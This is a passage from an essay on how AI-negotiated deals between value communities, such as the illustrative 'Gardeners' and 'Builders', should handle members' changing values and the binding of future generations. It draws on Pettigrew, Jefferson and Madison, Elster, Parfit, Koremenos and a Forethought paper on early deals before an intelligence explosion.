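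Members might also reject the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would dismiss this kind of reflection as confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their reflective self undesirably alien. They add that some might accept only reflection that takes certain beliefs, such as environmentalism, for granted. The Gardeners could tell their delegate to question everything except the value of wild land. The delegate could then correct their mistake about the bird but would never conclude that they should want fewer forests. That may be about the right amount of idealization for a negotiating mandate.

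### Projected members

The best case for a projected mandate is that future members will have to live with the deal. If it lasts for centuries, they will be nearly everyone it affects. In "Choosing for Changing Selves" (2021), an Open for Debate post based on his book, Pettigrew argues that people whose decisions affect their future selves have an obligation to take those selves' values into account. He adds that changing values also raise problems for whole societies trying to shape the far future.

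However, a projected mandate rewards anyone who can change the forecast. If the forecast for *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the break-even price for 100 wild units falls from 100 to 67. The Builders could try to lower the forecast by paying for a favourable survey, or by encouraging people who like houses to join the Gardeners. A faction of Gardeners who already wanted to sell could do the same. Neither group would have to persuade any current member. Even without manipulation, a forecast sixty years ahead is so uncertain that it might not show whether the members' *w* will be above or below 0.6.

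The deal also affects who the future members are. Suppose that if the Gardeners accept the developed land, people who enjoy living there will join and *w* will fall to 0.5. If they refuse, *w* will fall only to 0.8. Members would later approve of either decision, because those at 0.5 would be glad the community accepted and those at 0.8 would be glad it refused. The delegate can't find out what future members want before deciding, because their preferences depend on its decision.

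Pettigrew explains why "I'll be glad I did it" is a poor reason for a choice. In one of his examples, a reader choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one would be glad afterwards to have read either, but would be in much better spirits after the cheerful one. Pettigrew thinks the difference in spirits is what matters. For the Gardeners, the equivalent comparison is how much each possible set of future members would value what they actually had. After a refusal, members at 0.8 would value their 600 wild units at 480, while after an acceptance, members at 0.5 would value their 500 wild units and 150 developed ones at 325. Refusing looks better, even though the members who came after an acceptance would endorse having accepted.

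This comparison assumes that a point means the same to both groups, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether such comparisons are possible. The result here depends heavily on the choice of scale, because people who put more weight on wild land will give a higher score to any community that owns mostly wild land.

Asking for approval at more than one date doesn't solve the problem. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) considers a test that lets a government steer someone's choice if the person would approve afterwards. Steering people into parenthood might pass this test because parenthood had changed their values. Requiring approval beforehand as well can still allow a bad outcome. Someone might slightly prefer parenthood now and, after having a child, still prefer it but value both parenthood and childlessness far less. They would approve both times and end up with a life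 they valued very little.

Regret can be just as unhelpful. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Similarly, Gardeners who sold wild land might come to treasure what was left, while those who kept it all might tire of it and want houses. A delegate bargaining for projected members would then be wrong by their standards whether it sold the land or kept it.

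### Giving weight to past, present and future members

Pettigrew's own proposal avoids choosing a single set of values. He treats a person as a corporate entity made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides on behalf of them all. Simplified to a case where the consequences of each option are certain, the value of an option is

*V* = Σ α*ᵢ* *Uᵢ*

where *Uᵢ* is how much self *i* values the option and the weights α*ᵢ* add up to 1. He averages values but not beliefs about facts, because the present self's beliefs should already take account of all the available evidence. A delegate could follow the same rule by using today's best evidence about the land and averaging only what different members want from it.

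In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She would value the conservation job at 6 both now and later. She values police work at 2 now, but doing it would lead her to value it at 18. She should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight, since (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4. The same reasoning applies to the Gardeners' offer, which is worth −75 to current members and +25 to projected ones. The community should accept only if projected members get more than three-quarters of the weight.

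That could easily happen in a long deal. Suppose *w* falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 over sixty years and then stays there, and every year gets equal weight. The average over a sixty-year deal is 0.7, so the community refuses. For deals longer than 120 years, the average is below 0.6. With equal weights, the decision on a very long deal therefore depends mostly on the preferences of the people the delegate knows least about.

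Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires equal weights, which could leave people alienated from their own decisions. Current Gardeners could similarly find themselves carrying out a deal they thought was wrong. In one of his examples, Roshni is deciding whether to go to university and may give weight to the wishes of her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education. Pettigrew argues that people can also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values, because otherwise more extreme future values would have more influence. For example, if projected Gardeners put only 0.1 on wild land, the offer would be worth 125 to them, and giving them 37.5 percent of the weight would be enough for the delegate to accept it.

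Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives limited practical guidance because rationality barely constrains the weights. Burri also questions the closeness rule, which favors similar values. In Pettigrew's book, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity now, although he expects to want the money back when he retires. The closeness rule supports this commitment. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would rather spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity later. Under the same rule, she should commit to the portraits, even though her later values seem better.

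Some of this carries over well from a person to a group. The argument about Roshni's grandmother already involved two people, so it supports giving some weight to founders who made sacrifices for the community. Parfit also compared the boundaries between persons to the divisions between successive stages of a nation's history in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973).

Other parts carry over badly. A future self belongs to the same person whatever it comes to value, but someone who gives wild land a weight of 0.1 may be a Gardener only formally. It is understandable for a person to favour future selves with similar values. When a community does the same, current members give other people less weight for disagreeing with them. A community with bad values could use the rule to discount the people who would reform it.

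The most serious difference is in how much power the later party gets. In Open for Debate's version of the argument, the present self decides for now and later hands over to the next self. A deal that an AI system enforces for centuries may leave later members with nothing to decide, which is a reason to give those members more weight in permanent deals than in ones they could revise.

### Mixed mandates

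A community could let its current members decide and use their idealized preferences only to block decisions. Yudkowsky thought that as extrapolations become more distant and unpredictable, their power to require an action should shrink much faster than their power to block one. On that principle, the simulated thousand years of reflection could never make the Gardeners sell. But if current members were about to sell and the reflection pointed strongly against it, the delegate would stop and explain why.

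Current members could also be given the power to approve or reject anything an idealized process proposed. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to do this, but asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Americans in 1800 might have been horrified by America in 2000, and even some abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A veto is less worrying if the community can reconsider after refusing.

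A more promising combination lets current members decide within limits that protect later members, as long as those limits don't depend on a precise forecast. Suppose the Gardeners owned 150 developed units and the Builders offered 100 wild units in exchange. Current members would gain 75 and projected members would lose 25, so a rule against any loss to projected members would block the exchange. But if the forecast for *w* ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, later members could lose as much as 50 or gain as much as 50. A rule against any possible loss would block nearly every deal, and a rule based on the average would again reward people for manipulating the forecast.

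It would be safer to protect things that later members will probably need whatever they value. These include total resources, which, like wealth, are useful to people with different aims. They also include the ability to change course, since the community can build on wild land later but may never be able to restore land it has built on. The Gardeners might write, "Go by what members want today, and correct any mistake they would admit once you showed them the evidence. Never let our holdings fall below 500 units, and never give up more than a quarter of our wild land."

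With the mistake about the bird corrected and *w* at 0.8, a delegate with this mandate would require more than four developed units for each wild one. It would refuse 150 developed units for 100 wild ones, but it would accept 50 for 10. Members sixty years later might wish it had taken the bigger offer. They would still have the land to sell, unless the deal prevented it.

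## May the present bind the future? Dead-hand and precommitment arguments

The Gardeners' mandate left later members with land they could still sell. A delegate could sign terms that take that choice away, and it isn't obvious that current members have any right to authorise this. The dead-hand objection is that people no longer present have no right to rule those who are. The usual defence is precommitment, deliberately restricting one's own later choices, as people do when they put savings where they can't easily reach them.

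### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson tried to work out exactly how long one generation may bind another. He did so in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote from France in September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution. He started from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use it and take its produce without using it up. According to *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993), the claim was already commonplace.

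Jefferson argues that a man's right to his land ends when he dies, and the land returns to society. The law may pass it to his son on condition that the son pays his debts, but then the son owes the money because of the law. If the dead could bind their heirs by natural right, one man could run up debts that consumed the land's produce for generations. Jefferson thinks the same is true of all the members of a society together, except that no higher authority exists to pass a law between generations, which relate to each other as independent nations do. Each generation may therefore take on only the debts it can repay in its own time.

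To measure that time, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die at 55. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he uses the time it takes for most of the adults alive at signing to die. The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. Jefferson supposes a society with that many births a year, whose members die at the ages in the table. It would always have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years, after which, in his view, debts, laws and constitutions lapse, and enforcing them any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

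Because the number of adults stays constant, half of them would have come of age since the signing when the term ended. So even Jefferson's rule lets one generation bind many new adults for years. The rule also depends only on deaths. In the earlier Gardeners example, 400 of the 600 signatories were still members after twenty-five years, so their deal would still be valid under this rule even though the community's average view had moved 15 points. By year sixty, the deal would have lapsed.

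Jefferson considered the reply that laws don't need an expiry date if later generations can repeal them. He thought repeal was much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions capture councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law that expires is easier to escape than one that has to be repealed. This objection is stronger against a deal enforced by an AI system that nobody can overrule.

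### Madison's reply

Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He liked the principle as a curb on unjust burdens but doubted that a society could put it into practice. He argued that a constitution that expired every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk a period with no government. Letting ordinary laws expire could be worse, since most property rights depend on them. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people who wanted to renew the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones.

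A deal between communities most resembles what Madison called laws with irrevocable stipulations, meaning promises that a legislature cannot withdraw at will. He thought Jefferson was wrong about these in theory as well as in practice. He argued that nature gives the living the earth only in its natural state, so they owe something for any improvements by the dead that they enjoy. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, and nineteen years may be too short to repay them. An inherited debt passes Madison's test if the living owe no more than the dead advanced to them. He admitted that few of the burdens nations inherit would pass.

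By this test, later Builders owe the signatories something for sixty years of peace, because the signatories created it. But if the 400 units are unused land or unclaimed resources in space, nobody had improved them before the signing. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* compares Madison's argument with a passage claiming that landowners own only the value of their improvements and owe the community rent for the ground. On that view, the signatories could claim something from their successors in return for the peace and for anything they had built, but they had no special right to divide the land forever.

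Madison also argued that people can consent to established laws by not objecting to them. Without tacit assent, he thought, even majority rule would collapse, because it required the unanimous agreement of the first members and would need the express agreement of everyone who came of age later. This argument counts against Jefferson's proposal, since his nineteen-year term depends on a majority binding everyone else. But silence is weak evidence of consent when objecting would change nothing, and later members may have no effective way to object to terms that an AI system enforces.

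The same dispute soon became public in Britain. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He defended Parliament's settlement of the crown after the revolution of 1688, in which members had pledged their descendants' obedience as well as their own. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that Parliament could bind itself but had no right to bind later generations. He argued that old laws remain in force because the living could repeal them and choose not to. Paine therefore accepted something like Madison's tacit assent, but only where the living could repeal the law, which a permanently locked-in deal would not allow.

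### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release, and he is better off for losing that choice. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story as his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

As Rothwell recounts in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), Elster set conditions that distinguish precommitment from ordinary resolve. A person must act now in order to make a later decision more likely, and must do so by changing something in the outside world. A smoker who refuses to buy more cigarettes meets these conditions, but one who accidentally leaves a packet at home or only resolves to be strong does not.

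Elster suggested in passing that regular elections could be a way for an electorate to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. Even then, he thought no generation had a legitimate right to bind the next. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he called the suggestion a mistake, partly because a constitution may bind others and not those who wrote it. He wrote, "Society has neither an ego nor an id." A person can have one part that plans and another that gives in to temptation, but no group within a society has a special claim to be the part that plans.

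Elster also doubted that constitutions could bind at all. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied to the mast, but a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. International institutions can penalize breaking a commitment but can't make it impossible. An AI enforcer that no faction controlled could fill that role. This would largely answer Elster's doubt about whether a deal could hold, but would make his worry about binding other people more serious.

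The Gardeners' drift shows how little of the problem the Ulysses story covers. Most of the fall in their average came from newcomers replacing older signatories, and those newcomers never asked to be bound. The smaller part came from signatories who changed their minds, and binding them could protect them from themselves only if something had clouded their judgment.

Pelc opens *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer this is easy, because everyone knows what the Sirens' song does. Suppose the Gardeners tell their delegate at signing that wild land is sacred, and forty years later they tell it that wild land is overrated. The delegate has no comparable reason to think the earlier view was the sane one.

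### Disagreement and the power to act

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made this a general objection to constitutional precommitment. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's argument before trying to answer it. Ulysses knows that his later judgment will be worse than his present one. A later majority that rejects an earlier majority's view may not have worse judgment, because people disagree about justice in good faith. The balance of opinion has changed, and the earlier majority has no better claim to speak for the community. A compulsory delay would guard against a brief panic and still leave the final decision to the majority.

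Waldron's other objection is about who applies the restriction. Ulysses gives his crew precise orders, but constitutional principles are abstract and judges have to interpret them. A community that hands enforcement to judges is therefore following their judgment as well as its own earlier decision. An AI system that had questioned the signatories at length might follow their intentions more closely than judges do. This would reduce the problem of interpretation but not the disagreement between generations.

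The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional constraints on different grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks how government by consent can be compatible with a founding convention that pre-empts later consent. He answers partly that some rules create the power to act, just as rules of grammar make it possible to say something. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), he adds that Ulysses was already a captain whose crew obeyed him, whereas a scattered population can't give orders until it has rules about who belongs and how to count votes.

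The 600 Gardeners have the same problem. They can't authorise a delegate until they have decided who is a member and what counts as approval, so the founders have to settle those questions for everyone who comes later. Waldron replies that choosing a procedure is not really precommitment, because it doesn't rule out any particular decision. This seems right about the deal with the Builders. Holmes's argument supports keeping a stable membership list and voting rule, but not keeping a particular split, such as 600 to 400, forever.

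Kis thinks precommitment can be justified without assuming that anyone is irrational. Even among calm people who disagree, some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and this can be a reason to adopt such a procedure and make it hard to abandon. He argues that representative government is more likely to produce correct decisions than direct popular votes. The Gardeners could similarly require a year of study before any sale of old forest, without claiming to be wiser than their successors. Kis's argument would justify that requirement much more easily than a permanent ban on selling.

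Another defence is that the people who make a commitment and the people it later binds belong to the same collective self. Rothwell quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared citizens to members of a team who share in its victories and defeats whatever they contributed themselves. Waldron thinks this stretches the idea of a self too far. The defence is especially weak for a value community. A nation can keep its territory and institutions while its opinions change, but shared values are what make the Gardeners a community. The more those values drift, the less plausible it is that later Gardeners are the same collective self, and the more likely they are to want to leave the deal.

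Rothwell herself answers that people can have commitments they never chose. She accepts that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic and thinks that is the point of a constitution. She may be right that later members inherit the commitment, but she leaves open whether that is fair to them.

### Parfit's Russian

Parfit raises the same problem within a single life. In *Later selves and moral principles*, he describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates in several years. The young man intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as only a later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke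 the document.

The person who received a promise can usually cancel it. A smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes and then begs for one is an exception, because craving clouds the smoker's judgment. The middle-aged Russian's judgment is not clouded, so he can release his wife from her promise if he is the person she made it to. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably think he is not, because the young man she married has, in a sense, ceased to exist. On that view, nobody can now release her, and her promise is like one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

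The same reasoning counts against the young man. If his older self is too different a person to cancel the promise, the young man may have had no right to give away that person's inheritance. Parfit notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but plausibly I can bind only my present self to do it. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection.

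These conclusions depend on Parfit's view that personal identity over time is a matter of degree, and he claims only that the view makes them more plausible. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that living in such a world could be much harder than he allows. The argument doesn't need this view when applied to a community, because later Gardeners really are different people. An AI enforcer would be in the wife's position. The example gives it a reason to stay loyal to the signatories, but doesn't show that they had the right to give away what later members would otherwise have had.

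### Legislating without the future's consent

Trying to keep the future open can provoke a similar complaint. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass that may set in whatever shape people have given it. He argues that any values that get locked in should be open-minded and exploratory, and that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, accepts that MacAskill's intentions are good but objects that he and his movement presume to act as "humanity's (partial) legislator" without authority from either living or future people.

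Taken strictly, this objection rules out too much, because nobody can get consent from people who don't exist yet, and doing nothing also shapes their world. A permanent treaty and one that the Gardeners can revise every twenty years both impose something on later members, but the important difference is that later members can change the second.

Schliesser's complaint is stronger when it concerns people who disagree now. He argues that protecting a plurality of values is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded or don't want moral experiments. He borrows the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's idea that people's basic interest is in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, and that this matters more than being able to choose their own ends. Schliesser warns that ignoring this interest leads to indignation and political resistance.

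This suggests that the delegate should be much more reluctant to agree to a duty to clear an old forest for the Builders than to a limit of 600 units, even if the community would lose the same amount of land either way. The limit would frustrate later Gardeners who wanted more, but the duty could force them to take part in something they considered wrong.

### When the other side has already paid

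These arguments have mostly concerned what a group may do to its own successors, but a deal also has another party. Suppose the Builders agree to spend thirty years restoring a ruined valley for the Gardeners, who promise to pay them 50 units at the end. The Builders finish the work, which costs them the equivalent of 35 units. By then, most Gardeners are new members who care less about wild valleys and value the restored one at only 20 units. They vote to keep both the valley and the 50 units.

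Jefferson would say that later members owe nothing as a matter of right. He thought that even good-faith buyers of ancient privileges, such as perpetual monopolies, had bought something the seller had no right to sell, so any repayment would be generosity. In one of his examples, the French borrow from Genoa, pay no interest for nineteen years and then owe 12⅝ percent a year forever. A 5 percent payment that grows at 5 percent a year for nineteen years reaches about the same level (5 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 12.6), so the lenders lose nothing by waiting and later taxpayers bear the whole cost.

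That example is persuasive partly because the borrowers have "eaten, drank, and squandered" the money, whereas the Gardeners still have their valley. On Madison's principle, the Gardeners owe for the benefit they have received, which supports paying up to 20 units. Fairness to the Builders, who relied on the promise, supports paying the 35 units the work cost them. Paying the full 50 is justified only if the promise itself binds people who didn't make it, or if there is some other reason to honour it.

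One such reason is that communities need to be able to make credible promises. Law & Liberty's *Constraints on Democratic Decision Making Are Not Necessarily Anti-Democratic* gives the example of a contractor who won't fix a roof unless the customer has committed to pay. Holmes makes a similar point about governments, which can borrow more cheaply if lenders believe they will repay. Later Gardeners inherit the ability to make credible promises, and if they refuse to pay, perhaps nobody will restore another valley for them in advance. But this reason depends on their having more deals to make, so it would be much weaker after a single bargain that divided all the resources the two communities would ever have.

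Waldron's objection is much weaker here. It shows that later Gardeners may judge the exchange as competently as the signatories did, but the Builders have already done their work, whichever generation is right. The argument that the new members should pay therefore doesn't depend on their being weak-willed.

The Builders' reliance doesn't fully settle whether a community can bind its later members. It deserves protection only if it was reasonable, which depends partly on the answer to that question. Jefferson wanted the French constitution to declare that debts would be void after nineteen years, so that lenders would know in advance. If the Gardeners had given a similar warning, the Builders could have asked for earlier payment or refused to start. The Gardeners gave no warning, so they have a much weaker excuse for keeping everything.

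The parties also need to know who can cancel the debt. If the Gardeners made their promise only to the original Builders, nobody could release the Gardeners from it once those Builders had died, as with Parfit's promise to a dead friend. A promise to "the Builders and their successors" would avoid this. Schliesser's point about conscience affects the form of payment. If the 50 units contain a forest that later Gardeners consider sacred, they could offer other land of equal value to the Builders.

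In the original 600–400 deal, each community gave up the chance to fight for everything. Sixty years later, the Builders are the majority and the Gardeners can't get back the better odds they gave up. A Builder who demands better terms is therefore going back on an exchange after the Gardeners have done their part, which is a good reason not to let the Builders simply walk away. But the Gardeners' debt for the valley ends when they hand over 50 units or an agreed equivalent, whereas the original deal sets no point at which the Builders have given enough in return for the peace.

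## Credible commitment against room to adapt

The Gardeners and the Builders could avoid some of these problems by waiting a few decades before dividing anything. By then they would know more about the world and about what their members had come to want. But in a March 2026 paper, Forethought argues that some deals have to be made early, because they depend on neither side knowing who will come out ahead. Similarly, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it.

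### Deals that must come early or never

Forethought's main example is two great powers, such as the United States and China, shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast technological progress driven by AI. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

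Suppose each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so that the value of *r* units is log₁₀ *r*. Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a certain 100 units. If the powers agree to share equally, each gets 5,000 units for certain, fifty times what it would need to give up the gamble.

Together they need only 200 units to do as well as they would without a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

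| Leader's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Waiting reduces the surplus on average even when one side already leads. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent, and news next year is equally likely to move it to 81 or 99 percent. The surplus would then be about 8,256 or 879, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today. The leader has some reason to hold out for better terms. But because waiting shrinks the average surplus, the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share for signing now and still be better off than if they waited.

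These gains depend on how value grows with resources, as in the original contest between the Gardeners and the Builders. If value grew with the square root of resources instead of the logarithm, each side would need about 2,550 units to give up the gamble, and the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900. The Builders may value every unit equally, in which case they could have almost no reason to sign early.

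The calculation also assumes that both sides' aims stay the same, so that they learn only who is stronger as time passes. But a community that waits also learns what its later members want, and can act on that knowledge. This suggests settling ownership early and leaving decisions about use until later. Forethought similarly suggests that early deals could cover who owns resources but not what the owners do with them.

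### Guardrails

Early deals can also be foolish. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little money, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring people to pass a comprehension test before signing, capping what they can stake at perhaps 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, and voiding deals that were clearly misjudged on the evidence available at the time.

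Forethought proposes the cap for individuals, but it could also work well for larger groups. Suppose the two powers agree to pool only 10 percent of whatever they end up with and split the pool equally. The winner then has about 9,500 units and the loser about 501. On the logarithmic scale, this is as good as having 2,180 units for certain. It provides almost four-fifths of the improvement that full sharing would, because most of the benefit comes from ensuring that neither side ends up with almost nothing.

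The other two guardrails help less with value drift. Parties could agree in advance that a future AI model will cancel their deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms. That wouldn't help if the first Gardeners understood the terms perfectly but wanted something different from what their successors want. A test of understanding also doesn't cover the people who join in forty years, because they won't have taken it.

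### Promises that nobody can enforce

An early deal is worthless if the stronger side abandons it as soon as it can. Forethought accepts that reputation and sanctions would hardly deter a power that was about to win everything. It suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win outright and each could punish small violations. They could also install AI systems that would damage their own side if it cheated, or jointly build an enforcer stronger than either. Most of these arrangements require each side to inspect the other, but a decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

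Private groups can go to court, but courts may not enforce a promise to hand over part of a future allocation of space resources. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and such a promise could easily fall under that rule.

Without commitment, people may refuse changes that would benefit everyone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin give an example in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). An elite ruling an absolute monarchy could introduce a constitution. Both the elite and the middle class would benefit, because the middle class would feel secure enough to invest and the elite would collect more tax. However, the constitution would also give the middle class enough power to move to full democracy, which the middle class likes best and the elite likes least. A far-sighted elite therefore keeps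 the monarchy absolute.

Suppose the elite gets 10 a year under absolute monarchy, 12 under the constitution and 6 under democracy. If the middle class introduces democracy after a year of the constitution, the elite gains 2 once and then loses 4 every year, compared with absolute monarchy. It would accept the constitution only if it valued next year's income at less than a third of this year's. If the middle class could bind itself to stop at the constitution, the elite would gain 2 every year and have no reason to refuse. But the middle class can't credibly promise this, because it would have the power to break the promise.

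Value drift makes this worse. Suppose the Gardeners run a land council and want to give the Builders seats in exchange for engineering help. The Builders sincerely promise never to vote for development in old forests. The Gardeners may still refuse, because the Builders who hold those seats in thirty years will be different people who never made that promise. Elections create a similar problem for governments. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* models negotiations by a government that voters may replace with one that won't honour its agreements. The Gardeners could require a very large majority for any vote on old forests, but that would reassure them only if later members couldn't repeal the requirement first.

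Not knowing who will benefit from a deal helps people to sign it but doesn't keep them in it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that either side can leave at any moment. The agreement favours one side, but neither knows which until disputes arise. A side that keeps losing disputes has good reason to conclude that the agreement favours the other side, and to leave.

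### What rigidity costs

Now suppose that commitment is perfect and nobody can ever leave. A deal gains the Gardeners 10 a year while their values stay as they were at signing. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that their values shift for good, after which the deal costs them 15 a year. The chance that no shift has happened by year *t* is 0.98ᵗ, so the expected value in that year is

10 × 0.98ᵗ − 15 × (1 − 0.98ᵗ) = 25 × 0.98ᵗ − 15

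This falls to zero when 0.98ᵗ is 0.6, after about 25 years. A deal that ended then would be worth about 111 in total. If it continued, expected losses would cancel the earlier gains by about year 54, and a sixty-year deal would leave the Gardeners about 40 worse off than no deal.

The 25-year break-even point depends on invented numbers. It would be about 51 years with a 1 percent annual chance of a shift, and about 54 with a cost of 5 a year instead of 15. If a community changes mostly through cohort replacement, it might also drift, making the deal a little less welcome each year.

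The calculation also assumes that the later years should be judged by what later members want. A signatory whose wishes for the forest don't depend on later members' views would score the deal at 10 every year and see no reason to end it. The case for a limited term is therefore only as strong as the case for giving later members' views some weight.

If the Gardeners could leave as soon as their values shifted, they would keep the gains and avoid the losses, which would be worth about 344 over sixty years. Even if the Builders offered terms worth only 4 a year in return for that right, the total would be about 138, still more than the best fixed term provides. But the Builders can't verify such a shift, so the Gardeners could claim one whenever they wanted better terms. Builders who expected this might refuse to sign.

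### Short terms and renewal

A fixed-term deal ends on a known date and both sides decide whether to renew it, so nobody has to prove that anything has changed. The table below uses the same numbers and assumes that the Gardeners keep renewing until their values shift. It shows the total expected value, with and without subtracting 20 for each round of negotiation.

| Length of each term | Negotiating is free | Each negotiation costs 20 |
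|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 475 | −525 |
| 5 years | 444 | 236 |
| 10 years | 405 | 296 |
| 25 years | 279 | 229 |

If negotiating were free, the shortest term would be best. With the cost of negotiating included, a ten-year term is the best of these options, and annual negotiation is far worse than having no deal. AI delegates could make negotiating much cheaper, which would favour shorter terms.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos developed a formal model of this choice for states in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Two states don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them, and they learn by trying it. In the simplest version, they choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. The model deducts something from a state's payoff for renegotiating or for breaking an agreement early. The more uncertain the states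 are about how the gains will be divided, the more a renegotiation is worth to them. It is worth less when there is a lot of noise, meaning changes in outcomes unrelated to the agreement. If wildlife on the Gardeners' land recovers over ten years, they may be unable to tell whether the deal or a run of wet summers caused the recovery, and they will have learned little they can use in a renegotiation.

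States often choose limited terms. In a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* finds that the typical agreement has an end date. More than 80 percent of economic agreements have one, as do just over half of environmental ones. In a formal test, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) finds that states use limited terms more when they face more uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Haftel and Thompson's *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018) argues that investment treaties follow a similar pattern, with states reopening them after learning more about their legal and political consequences.

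A limited term can even make a promise more believable. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. They could all accept quotas that would soon expire, and each had an interest in keeping to them until then. Later agreements changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. A permanent quota would have put the African producers in much the same position as the Builders sixty years after signing, who were held to an old share while their population grew.

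The main case study in the 2001 article is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations, the Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst, as *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts, and Italy proposed a limited term. The treaty began with a 25-year term. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* notes that its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The members still hold regular review conferences, but Horovitz and Schneider (2026) report that this year's was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Horovitz and Schneider don't consider that catastrophic for the treaty, which remains in force whether or not its members agree on anything new.

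A trial period followed by a permanent agreement makes sense when experience resolves the uncertainty, as it does in Koremenos's model. But experience doesn't resolve uncertainty about how values will drift. After 25 years, the Gardeners may know how the deal works and still not know what their grandchildren will want. If they made the deal permanent then, they would face the same risk of a shift in values as the signatories did, with no end date to limit the losses.

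Another weakness of renewal is that bargaining power may shift before the terms are renegotiated. The 2001 model leaves this out, though it does let new information affect the new terms. Forethought considers a staged deal that covers only the resources people are likely to use within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger when the deal is renegotiated, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose much of the insurance it agreed to. Both sides also know when the deadline is, so they might race to be stronger by then, and the original deal could collapse before it expires.

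The danger depends on what expires. Brazil lost about eight percentage points of a quota and could still sell coffee. If a deal that divides all future resources lapses just as one side becomes able to take everything, the other side could lose its whole share. The Gardeners and the Builders could safely renegotiate the rules for managing a shared river every ten years, but letting their basic shares lapse on the same schedule would be much riskier.

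### A guaranteed minimum with freedom above it

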